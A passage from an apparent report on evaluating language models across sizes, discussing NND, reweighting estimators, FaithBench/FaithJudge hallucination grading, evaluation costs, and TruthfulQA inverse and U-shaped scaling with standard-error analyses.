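But unfamiliar text can have the opposite effect, because a model's probabilities are less informative for text that it would be unlikely to write. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, studied this with models that translate from English to German. They paired correct translations with copies that contained one deliberate error, such as deleting the German equivalent of "un-" from "unexpectedly". When people had written the correct translations, a large model gave them the higher probability in 94.0% of pairs, and a smaller model trained to imitate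 it did so in 78.3%. When commercial translation systems had written them, the figures were 96.7% and 93.9%. The gap between the two models thus fell from about 16 points to 3. (Part of the change may come from the sentences themselves, since the researchers dropped machine translations that they couldn't check automatically.)

Vamvas and Sennrich also tested errors that translation models almost never make, such as replacing a noun with *Ding*, the German for "thing". With human-written translations, the smaller model still gave the wrong version the higher probability in about 5% of pairs. Failing such a test therefore doesn't mean that a model would make the mistake. They recommend building pairs from machine-written text, which NND already does. But an answer from GPT-3 may still be very unlike anything a Macaw with 770 million parameters would write.

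### Preferring a good answer and writing one

A model can also pass a test but answer the question wrongly. In the snowball example, the first token is "No" with probability 0.35 and "Yes" with probability 0.2. If the remaining 0.45 all belonged to "Only", as the start of "Only for an hour", a model that always picked the most probable token would pass the test but write the wrong answer. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse can also happen, since a poorly calibrated model might write one good answer and still rank other people's answers badly.

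NND also doesn't measure how often a model would write either answer. A pass counts the same whether the model would produce the good answer half the time or once in a billion attempts. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that the only kind of evaluation that respects both people's preferences and the frequency of outputs is a form of win rate, or how often people prefer one model's outputs to another's. Measuring a win rate requires judgments of what the model itself writes.

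In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran essentially the same test on four chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama 2 7B Chat, using existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability only 53% to 54% of the time with length normalisation, and 40% to 42% of the time without it. Whether these models score slightly above chance or well below it therefore depends on length normalisation, and it isn't obvious which version is right. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to make a model write text according to its length-normalised probabilities, so the normalised figure may not describe its behaviour.

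They also followed a model with 2.8 billion parameters during training on human preferences. Its results on the pairs improved throughout, but its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose at first and then fell. This is a problem for using NND on chat models, particularly if a developer tunes some sizes more heavily than others. It matters less for families like GPT-2 in the Quiz Design study, where every size had the same simple training on example questions.

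### Reweighting the old grades

Another way to reuse old labels is to estimate the new model's score directly. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, adapt a standard statistical method called inverse propensity scoring. In its simplest form, for single graded answers, it is

estimated score = average of [grade × P(answer under new model) / P(answer under old model)]

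If the new model is half as likely as the old one to write a certain answer, that answer's grade counts half as much. Unlike NND, this takes account of how often the new model would write each answer, and the estimate is correct on average as long as the old model could have written anything that the new one might. (*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar correction for training, where it saves developers from collecting new human comparisons every time the model changes.)

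Bhargava and colleagues note that when the models differ a lot, a few answers get very large weights, which gives the estimate a high variance. Their first experiments used simulated problems with only seven possible responses to each query, whereas the number of possible paragraphs is practically unlimited.

Reweighting has done badly on real open-ended text. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five model configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-5 in place of human graders. A common version of reweighting put only 38% of pairs of configurations in the right order, and a version with stabilised weights put 47% in the right order, about the same as tossing a coin. For configurations that differed meaningfully, only 19% to 49% of the old answers looked like typical text from the new configuration. Generating new answers and scoring them with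 a corrected automatic judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly. Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting may still work for short outputs or near-identical models.

Reweighting wouldn't work on Challenge 300 either, even though its answers are short. Tafjord and Clark turned off the randomness in GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, so each model could give only one answer to each question. The grades of those answers contain no information about any other answer a smaller model might give.

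### Use on current models

Anyone can run NND on a model with public weights, including every size in families such as Llama 3.1. For a closed model, the provider's interface must return the probability of text that another model wrote. In 2025, OpenAI's chat interface returned probabilities only for newly generated tokens, which is not enough, and Anthropic's returned none. Laban and colleagues already had to exclude GPT-3 from their check because they lacked access.

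Near-Negative Distinction is also harder to apply to models that reason before they answer, because the probability of their final answer depends on that reasoning and the old graded answers don't include any. The evaluator could score the answers without the reasoning, but that wouldn't test the model as people use it.

The tests also become outdated because new models make new kinds of mistakes. A model that easily avoids the errors of 2021 may have weaknesses that don't appear in any of the old answers. Laban and colleagues therefore recommend NND only as a temporary extension of a human evaluation, for a few generations of models, after which people should grade new outputs and turn those grades into new tests. For Macaw, an evaluator could check the NND trend by grading some of the smaller models' published answers.

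## FaithBench: mostly the smallest model of each family graded

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how often language models make unsupported claims when they summarise a text. Vectara, a company that has ranked models by such errors since 2023, developed it with university researchers and released it in October 2024. People checked summaries from ten models in eight families. Tafjord and Clark graded the largest model of each family, but Bao, Li and colleagues mostly graded the smallest one in the latest generation. They reasoned that more people use small, affordable models, so results about them would be more useful.

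Six families have one model each: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command-R and Qwen2.5 7B. GPT has two from different generations, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 has two sizes, 70 and 8 billion parameters, which the team included to assess the effect of size. "Smallest" is loose because Qwen2.5 also comes in versions with 3, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, and Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier. As with Challenge 300, the ranking of the ten models mixes the effects of size and training.

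### How the grading worked

In this benchmark a hallucination is any claim that the source passage doesn't support, even a true one. If a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless contains a hallucination. Annotators marked each suspect stretch of text with one of three labels:

- *Unwanted*: a clear and unwelcome error, such as "No birds can fly" when the passage says only that penguins can't.
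- *Benign*: an addition that common knowledge or logic supports, such as giving President Biden's first name.
- *Questionable*: a case on which people could reasonably differ, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours and 45 minutes.

Each summary then took the most severe label that any annotator had given it, with questionable ranked between benign and unwanted.

Eleven people labeled the summaries, about half of them graduate students and the rest machine learning engineers. At least two of them read each batch of 50 summaries, and most batches had a third reader. They first worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.75 for telling unwanted summaries from fully consistent ones. It was only 0.58 when the questionable cases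 counted as a separate class.

The final benchmark has 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 passages, and annotating them took between 1,500 and 2,250 readings. Adding a second size for each of the six single-model families would have meant 450 more summaries, or 60% more work. Bao and colleagues say that the "tremendous amount of labor" kept them from covering several sizes per family. This explains why most families have only one model, but not why it is a small one, since a summary by a model with 70 billion parameters takes about as long to check as one by a smaller model in the same family.

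### Llama 3.1: 70 billion parameters against 8 billion

The two Llama models are the only pair in FaithBench that differ mainly in size. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and the standard errors treat the two sets of summaries as independent.

| A summary counts if its worst label is | 70B | 8B | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 36 (48.0%) | 40 (53.3%) | 4 summaries, 5.3 points | 8.2 points |
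| Unwanted or questionable | 41 (54.7%) | 50 (66.7%) | 9 summaries, 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| Unwanted, questionable or benign | 51 (68.0%) | 58 (77.3%) | 7 summaries, 9.3 points | 7.2 points |

In their 2024 preprint, Bao and colleagues reported rates of 47.5% and 54.1% for unwanted hallucinations. The text mentions 66 passages, but the percentages fit 61. With 61 passages, the gap was again four summaries, or 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 9 points. In the two broader categories, the gaps were nine and eight summaries.

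A difference of four summaries is too small to show which model is better. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about half the time. The 95% interval runs from an 11-point advantage for the small model to a 21-point advantage for the large one. To detect a true difference of 5.3 points with 80% power, the team would have needed about 1,370 passages for each model.

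The broader categories look more promising, with gaps of 1.5 and 1.3 standard errors, but chance alone would produce gaps that large about 13% and 20% of the time. The three rows also aren't independent evidence, because the other two include every summary in the first. The gap widens from four summaries to nine entirely because of the "questionable" label, which was the worst label for ten of the small model's summaries and five of the large one's. Annotators disagreed about that label more than about clear errors.

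### What pairing by passage could add

The standard errors above are probably too large, because both models summarised the same passages and will tend to fail on the same ones. Only passages on which the verdicts differ show which model is better. If b is the number of passages where only the 8B model hallucinated, c the number where only the 70B model did, and N the number of all passages, then

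standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Pairing can't make the first row, unwanted hallucinations, significant at the usual 5% level. In that row, b − c is 4. If the models got the same verdict on 59 of the 75 passages, b would be 10 and c would be 6. The standard error would then fall from 8.2 points to 5.3, which is still as large as the gap. In the most favourable case, the large model failed only where the small one also failed, so b is 4 and c is 0. Even then, by an exact test, two equally good models would produce a result this lopsided one time in eight.

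It could do so for the second row, where the gap is nine summaries and the difference is significant if the two models got the same verdict on at least 58 of the 75 passages. In the third row, the models would need the same verdict on at least 66, which seems unlikely. The published totals don't include these counts, but anyone can compute them from the data Bao and colleagues released.

The team could have learned more from the same labour by grading sixteen models, including two sizes in each of seven families, on 47 passages each. The standard error for any one pair would have risen from about 8 points to 10. But if the families' errors were roughly independent, the standard error for the average gap over seven families would have been about 4 points, half that of the single Llama comparison.

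### What the choice of hard passages does

Bao and colleagues also saved labour by choosing which passages to grade. They ran five automatic detectors on summaries Vectara had already collected, and called a summary challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. They kept 115 passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, then dropped passages that were incoherent or full of unfamiliar sports terms. They reasoned that software can already catch obvious hallucinations, so people should spend their time on the disputed ones.

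Grading only hard passages is sensible for testing detectors, but it makes differences between model sizes harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 passages are hard, and that a large model hallucinates on 48% of these and a small one on 53%. On the 900 easy passages, the rates are 1% and 5%. Overall, the large model hallucinates 5.7% of the time and the small one 9.8%, or about 1.7 times as often. On the hard passages, the ratio is only 1.1. An evaluator who graded only those would conclude that size hardly matters, although a user with ordinary documents would notice the difference.

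The selection of passages could make small models look better or worse than they are. If small models make more blatant mistakes, the detectors will agree about them, and passages with many such mistakes will drop out, which would hide some of the small models' weakness. But most of the ten models are small, so whether a passage reached the threshold of seven depended mainly on them. The selection may therefore favour passages that are unusually tricky for small models, which would exaggerate their weakness. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for challenging samples.

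Earlier work on another kind of filtering shows how much selection can disturb a ranking. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined tests from which an algorithm had removed items using a chosen "adversary" model. When the adversary was strong, nearly all models scored between 35% and 45% on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, so a few answers could change a model's rank. The filtered tests could also be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the adversary. FaithBench is less exposed to both problems because its rates of unwanted hallucination still range from 40% to 73% and its selection drew on ten models' summaries and five detectors.

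A benchmark can find a strong effect of model size or almost none depending on the type of items it includes, as well as their difficulty. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) measured how often models invent things when they write code. On requests for something theoretically impossible, the rate fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. On requests involving plausible but nonexistent software packages, even the largest models made something up 85% of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, both had an overall rate of 46%.

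### FaithJudge: human labels as examples for an automatic judge

FaithBench's labels can also help to grade models that its annotators never saw. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, presented FaithJudge, which works as follows:

1. A new model summarises one of the FaithBench articles.
2. An automatic judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, receives that summary and the article.
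3. The judge also receives the earlier summaries of the same article, with the passages that annotators marked, their labels and their notes.
4. It decides whether the new summary contains a hallucination.

The examples show the judge where a particular article tends to mislead models. In one case Tamber and colleagues describe, an article about an explosion called a chemical "reportedly carcinogenic" and said its factory had originally been planned for another city. Grok-3's summary called the chemical carcinogenic and said the factory had moved from that city. FaithJudge flagged both changes.

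Like Near-Negative Distinction, FaithJudge reuses old labels, but it evaluates the new model's own output and also works on closed models. The main resource it needs is computing time for the judge.

To test FaithJudge, the team hid the labels of one summary at a time and gave the judge the other nine with their labels. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hallucinated summaries that the judge flags and the share of consistent ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. On summaries that annotators had found either consistent or unwanted, FaithJudge scored 84.0%, compared with 68.8% at best for the same model without examples. On the leaderboard's set of articles, with questionable and benign summaries included and counted as hallucinated, the scores were 77.6% and 65.2%. FaithJudge also came closer than Vectara's older detector to the human annotators' ranking of the ten models. It put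 6 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order, while the older detector did so for 16.

These errors affect comparisons between sizes. The judge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%). If those shares were the same for every model, and leaving aside the ambiguous labels, a model with a true hallucination rate r would receive a measured rate of

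0.13 + 0.68 × r

A true gap of 12 points would then appear as about 8. The formula also predicts that the judge will underestimate the hallucination rates of models that hallucinate often. Tamber and colleagues found this for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, the three with the most unwanted hallucinations in FaithBench. Evaluators can correct such errors statistically with a few more human labels if they know how the errors differ between models.

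### The leaderboard by size

Adding a model to Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) requires no new human labels, so Vectara could include many sizes. The benchmark lists 46 entries, some of which are the same model with different reasoning settings. Each produced 511 responses. These were summaries of 72 FaithBench articles, plus summaries, answers and business descriptions based on RAGTruth, an older dataset with human labels for six models. The table gives the results for the two families with the most sizes.

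| Model | Hallucinated responses, all tasks (%) | Hallucinated summaries of FaithBench articles (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 76.3 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.7 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 56.0 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.0 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.2 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67.7 | 54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 32 |
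| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4 | 32 |

Qwen models hallucinate much less as they get larger, up to 32 billion parameters, after which the improvement stops. The difference between the two largest models is eight responses out of 511, well within sampling error. FaithBench's decision to grade Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters therefore mattered a great deal, because by this measure the 32B version would have hallucinated half as often.

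The gap between the Llama models depends heavily on the task. The 8B and 70B models tie on the FaithBench articles, which is consistent with the small human-graded gap, but 72 articles are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Over all tasks, the 70B model leads by 12 points. Most of that lead comes from one task, writing descriptions of businesses from structured data, where the 8B model hallucinated 77 times in 150 and the 70B model 33 times. The 70B model also belongs to a later release, Llama 3.3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

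Results across product tiers were mixed. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4.1 mini (11.9% against 15.7%), but Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3%) and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) were nearly equal. Claude Sonnet 4 (18.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (19.6%) were also nearly equal without extended reasoning, but Opus did better by four points with extended reasoning.

The leaderboard may overstate the steep part of the trend. FaithJudge also flags invalid responses, such as failed attempts to summarise, and the leaderboard counts them as hallucinations, which probably inflates the rates of the smallest models most. If FaithJudge missed 19% of every model's hallucinated summaries, it could flag at most about 81% of any model's output. But it flagged 89% of the smallest Qwen's summaries of FaithBench articles, so it probably misses fewer errors when a model is very weak. If so, the leaderboard exaggerates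 the differences between very small and medium-sized models relative to those among large ones.

### When running the model is the expensive part

Labour limited the number of models in FaithBench, but in other evaluations the obstacle is the price of the models themselves. As mentioned earlier, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (November 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on only one of nine tasks because of their price. A computer checks each model's answers against reference labels, such as the part of speech of each word in an 18th-century letter, so an extra model needs no human grading and costs only the number of items times the price per answer.

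That price ranged from about $0.00002 per answer for the cheapest model in the benchmark to about $0.28 for the most expensive, GPT-5.4 Pro. At $0.28 per answer, the task that Astra and Fable did complete, which asks for the function of the word "like" in 115 snippets of conversation, would cost $32. A task with 7,489 words of early modern English would cost about $2,100. Human graders charge about the same to read an expensive model's answer as a cheap one's, so a shortage of human labels limits how many models an evaluator can include, while high running costs exclude the largest models in particular.

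Other automatic benchmarks have the same problem. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that in 2022 the fees for running one model through HELM, a large set of automatic tests, ranged from $85 to $10,926. The highest bill was for Jurassic-1 jumbo, one of the four models graded on Challenge 300. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared several automatic judges with human labels and found that Claude Opus 5 matched them best. Running it on the full dataset would have cost too much, so a cheaper model, Kimi K3, did most of the judging.

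The linguistic benchmark has many gaps, with results for only 198 of its 432 combinations of model and task. To compare what it calls families, it fills the missing scores by regression:

logit(accuracy) = family effect + task effect

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. A family that does well on the tasks it attempted gets a high family effect and therefore high predicted scores on the others. Observed scores stay unchanged. The chart's families are mostly successive versions of one product tier, such as Gemini 3 Flash to 3.8 Flash, so it doesn't compare sizes within a family as this report uses the term. The regression leaves out Astra and Fable because it covers only families with at least three runs per task.

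Even if the formula included them, it would still assume that a strong family has the same lead in logits on every task. The benchmark's results show that this can fail badly for a smaller model. On classifying adverbial clauses, the best score was about 98% and Qwen3.8 27B got over 90%. On deciding whether Old English nouns were singular or plural, the best score was again about 98%, but the same model got 61%. A regression given only the first result would have predicted around 90% for the second.

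Running the expensive models on part of each task would have been safer. With 115 items from each of the nine tasks, a task score near 95% has a standard error of about 2 points. Running those items would cost roughly $290 per model at GPT-5.4 Pro's price.

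## TruthfulQA: every size graded, and the largest models did worse

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used it to test 14 models from four families and graded every answer by hand. In three of the four families, the largest model gave the fewest true answers.

Lin and colleagues had predicted that larger models would do worse. A language model learns to imitate text, much of it from the web, so a larger model should be better at reproducing popular errors as well as facts. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that you smash a mirror, a middle-sized model's was that the mirror shatters into a million pieces, and the largest model's was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues called the trend of larger models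 scoring worse "inverse scaling".

The models are long obsolete, and we can infer little about current models from their scores. The study is still useful because it has human grades for every model size, which lets readers check what a cheaper design would have missed.

### How the grading worked

For most models, the prompt included six example questions with answers before the real question. One example, "What is the square root of banana?", had the answer "I have no comment", which demonstrated that declining to answer was allowed. Graders didn't know which model had written each answer. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, such as "mostly true" or "contradiction", and each label had a fixed truth score from 0 to 1. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as true.

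An answer also counted as true if it said nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. The team therefore graded separately whether each answer was informative.

The 14 models produced 11,438 answers, and the largest GPT-3 produced another 4,085 with five other prompts, for a total of about 15,500. About 80% closely matched a reference answer the team had already written, and another 19% were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense, so the graders rarely had to look anything up. This probably explains how the team could label so many answers.

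| Model | True (%) | Informative (%) | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-Neo/J 125M | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-Neo/J 1.3B | 37.9 | 74.5 | 16.2 |
| GPT-Neo/J 2.7B | 40.0 | 78.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT-Neo/J 6B | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-2 117M | 35.4 | 68.8 | 12.4 |
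| GPT-2 1.5B | 29.3 | 89.8 | 20.8 |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 58.0 | 49.2 | 8.0 |
| UnifiedQA 220M | 56.9 | 51.2 | 8.6 |
| UnifiedQA 770M | 49.7 | 62.3 | 12.2 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 54.0 | 64.5 | 19.1 |

GPT-Neo/J is an open imitation of GPT-3 with different training data. Lin and colleagues highlight that its largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The 17% is a difference in percentage points, and the parameter counts in the table give a size ratio closer to 48. This drop and GPT-3's drop of 16.6 points are each about seven standard errors. GPT-2's drop of 6.1 points is 2.6 standard errors. UnifiedQA's drop of 4 points could be chance, and its largest model did better than its second-largest.

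### Fewer true answers, but not fewer useful ones

Informativeness rose with size in every family, and the largest model in each gave more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. For GPT-3, the share of such answers rose by 4 points, while the share that were true but uninformative fell from 22.8% to 2.2%. That drop more than accounts for GPT-3's decline in truthfulness.

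Among GPT-3's informative answers, the share that were true hardly changed, at 19.5% for the smallest model and 18.6% for the largest. But the larger models gave informative answers more often, to questions chosen because the popular answer is wrong. This could matter to a user, because the share of all answers that were informative and false rose from 58.5% to 79.4%.

### What the largest models alone would have shown

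If Lin and colleagues had graded only the largest model in each family, they would have reported four scores: 54.0% for UnifiedQA, 29.3% for GPT-2, 26.8% for GPT-Neo/J and 20.4% for GPT-3. Apart from UnifiedQA, the bigger models did worse, but the models also differ in their training data. As with the Challenge 300 scores, we can't tell from one size per family whether size or training data explains the difference.

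The largest GPT-3 model scored 8.9 points below the largest GPT-2 model, a difference of about four standard errors. The smaller models' scores contradict the conclusion, easily drawn from the largest models alone, that GPT-3's training was to blame. At 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored 2.6 points above the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which is within sampling error. GPT-Neo at 1.3 billion beat the same GPT-2 model by 8.6 points, although the largest GPT-Neo scored slightly below it. GPT-2 came second among the largest models but last among the smallest, so the ranking of families also depended on model size.

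Grading only the largest model in each of the four families would have taken 3,268 labels. Spread over all 14 models, the same number would have covered 233 questions per model. The standard error of GPT-3's drop would have risen from 2.2 points to 4.1, but the 16.6-point drop would still have been about four times the standard error. With that many labels, the team could have found inverse scaling in GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J but would probably have missed the smaller decline in GPT-2.

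Lin and colleagues tried other prompts only on the largest model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A prompt that told it to avoid common myths, and to decline to answer unless certain, raised its score from 20.4% to 58.1%, a much bigger change than model size made. They expected such instructions to help larger models more, but had no results from smaller models with these prompts to compare. If they were right, inverse scaling might weaken or disappear when users ask for the truth.

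### Questions chosen to fool the largest GPT-3

The most serious objection to the result is that Lin and colleagues selected some of the questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3. They discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them.

As with Challenge 300, questions aimed at the largest model could lower its score more than those of the smaller ones, and here that could produce inverse scaling by itself. The team therefore published average truth scores for the unfiltered questions alone, and subtracting these from the overall results gives the scores for the filtered ones. For GPT-3, on a scale from 0 to 100, they are:

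| Questions | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 437 filtered | 28.8 | 30.3 | 21.7 | 14.4 |
| 380 unfiltered | 37.8 | 31.6 | 25.8 | 28.4 |

GPT-3's drop from its smallest to its largest model is 14.4 points on the filtered questions and 9.4 on the unfiltered ones. GPT-Neo/J's drop on the unfiltered questions is similar, at 9.7 points, and both unfiltered drops are nearly three standard errors. Filtering therefore seems to have exaggerated inverse scaling without creating it. But GPT-3's decline from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters comes entirely from the filtered questions. On the unfiltered questions, the larger of these two models did slightly better, though the difference is within sampling error.

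The unfiltered questions aren't neutral either, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning what fooled the largest GPT-3. They point out that they didn't test questions on GPT-Neo/J while writing them, and it showed the same trend. This is some evidence that question selection doesn't fully explain the trend, but GPT-Neo/J was trained similarly to GPT-3 and may share some of its weaknesses.

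They also ran two experiments to find out whether odd wording, rather than the misconceptions, was tripping up the larger models:

- For the control questions, they changed one to three words to remove the misconception. "Where did fortune cookies originate?" became a question about chocolate chip cookies. On these, larger models did better in every family.
- They also paraphrased the original questions. Scores barely changed, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones. (An automatic judge graded these answers.)

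Together these make it unlikely that wording explains most of the effect. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to rule out a subtler weakness, related to the meaning of the questions but not to imitation.

### GPT-judge

The team had enough graded answers to train an automatic judge. GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, labels an answer to a TruthfulQA question as true or false. Each training example contained a question, an answer and the correct label. About 6,900 of the answers were reference answers, and about 15,500 were model answers graded by humans.

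To test the judge on held-out models, Lin and colleagues trained a version on three families and compared its verdicts with the human grades for the fourth. They report an accuracy of 90–96%. Their detailed results show that this range describes the largest models better than the smallest:

| Held-out family | Accuracy on smallest model (%) | Accuracy on largest model (%) | Drop in true answers, human grades (points) | Drop in true answers, GPT-judge (points) |
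|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 90.2 | 96.2 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 83.1 | 93.5 | 16.8 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 | 89.1 | 91.9 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| UnifiedQA | 86.8 | 91.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The judge's error rate on the smallest GPT-Neo was about two and a half times its error rate on the largest. If the team had collected human grades for only the largest models, it would have measured judge accuracies between 91% and 96% and might have assumed that the judge worked equally well on small models.

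Part of this difference comes from how often each model was wrong. A judge that called every answer false would have been 79.6% accurate on the largest GPT-3 and 56.4% accurate on the smallest GPT-Neo. Small models also gave more irrelevant answers, which the reference answers didn't cover well.

Human grades for several sizes also made it possible to check whether GPT-judge reproduced the scaling trends. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a judge with 90% accuracy could still get a trend wrong if it were too lenient towards one size and too harsh towards another. GPT-judge ranked the sizes within every family in the same order as the human graders, and its estimates of the drops were within 3 points of theirs. For UnifiedQA, though, a 3-point difference made a small drop look almost twice as large.

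These tests held out models but not questions, so the judge had been trained on true and false answers to every question. Its accuracy on new questions could be much lower. It also had trouble with long answers, particularly ones that mixed true and false statements, which makes it a doubtful choice for grading modern chatbots.

### Later models and U-shaped scaling

An appendix to *TruthfulQA* gives human-graded results for only the largest models from four later projects, including DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT. For the smaller sizes, it gives only multiple-choice results, because grading free text was too expensive. On the multiple-choice version, scores in several of the new families rose again at the largest sizes, although slowly.

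Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found the same pattern on other tasks. They tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters, on eleven tasks from a competition to find examples of inverse scaling. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell and then rose as the models grew, which they called U-shaped scaling, and on one, scores rose throughout. They cite TruthfulQA as an earlier example of a U shape.

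Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that such tasks contain a "distractor", an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. For example, one task asks for a new ending to a famous quotation, and the distractor is to repeat the original. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones do the intended task. A popular misconception could also be a distractor. Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and on many of the tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports for a task on resisting instructions hidden in a text.

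The two-ended design recommended earlier for small budgets can miss U-shaped scaling. On questions containing a negation, the four PaLM models scored 43.7%, 46.3%, 29.0% and 40.0%, from smallest to largest. Testing only the smallest and largest models would have shown a decline of less than 4 points, without the dip in between.

By 2025, larger models were usually more truthful. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, tested Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models on TruthfulQA with an automatic judge. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to answer users. For Llama 3 in English, the percentages of truthful answers were:

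| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.3 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 66.2 | 75.9 |

Instruction tuning made a much larger difference than size. But it can't fully explain why inverse scaling disappeared, because the larger base models also did at least as well as the smaller ones in all three families.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues also had people grade 100 answers from each instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. In English, the 8B and 70B models tied at 67% truthful. The standard error of that difference is nearly 7 points, so the tie is compatible with the judge's gap of about 10 points. In Basque, where the gap was larger, people rated 48% of the 70B model's answers truthful and 34% of the 8B model's.

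Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, agree that the inverse trend no longer holds, even for base models. But they say the exact trend on the original free-text task is unclear, because nobody has repeated the evaluation rigorously. Most of the evidence that the trend reversed comes from automatic scores, while the original finding relied on human grades.

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compiled multiple-choice scores for 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, scores fell and then rose as models got larger, with the estimated turning point ranging from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. Scores did not fall first in families trained on carefully selected data, such as Phi. Amin's explanation, a bottleneck in the models' final layer, is speculative, and the turning points are rough. Pythia is one of the best-covered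 families, and its turning point is estimated at 3.5 billion, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. If turning points do vary this much, two models of the same size from different families could be on opposite sides of their families' turning points.

### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice versions

Much of this later evidence depends on multiple-choice questions. In the original version of these questions, several wrong options are often paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker can rule them out without knowing the answer. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules of this kind could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question.

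Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which suggests they had not relied much on the extra options.

But the new version has shortcuts too. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. It separated right from wrong answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negations were the most useful clue, which is partly unavoidable because the right answer to so many questions is that a popular belief is false. The paper also cites a language model that reached 83% after training on the answer options alone.

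Removing the pairs that made these shortcuts work best left 476 of 790 and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.915 between the full and reduced sets. Still, if larger models are better at finding shortcuts, multiple-choice scores could rise with size even when truthfulness doesn't. This objection doesn't apply to the free-text answers that people graded in 2021.

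Errors in the reference answers affect both formats. Lin and colleagues recruited an outside checker who disagreed with 7% of a sample, though they attributed some of this to the checker's mistakes. *HalluLens* (2025) warns that some reference answers are wrong or outdated. Outdated answers probably distort comparisons between old and new families more than comparisons between sizes within a family, because models in the same family usually learn from data of a similar age.

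### Text simplification: larger models did better

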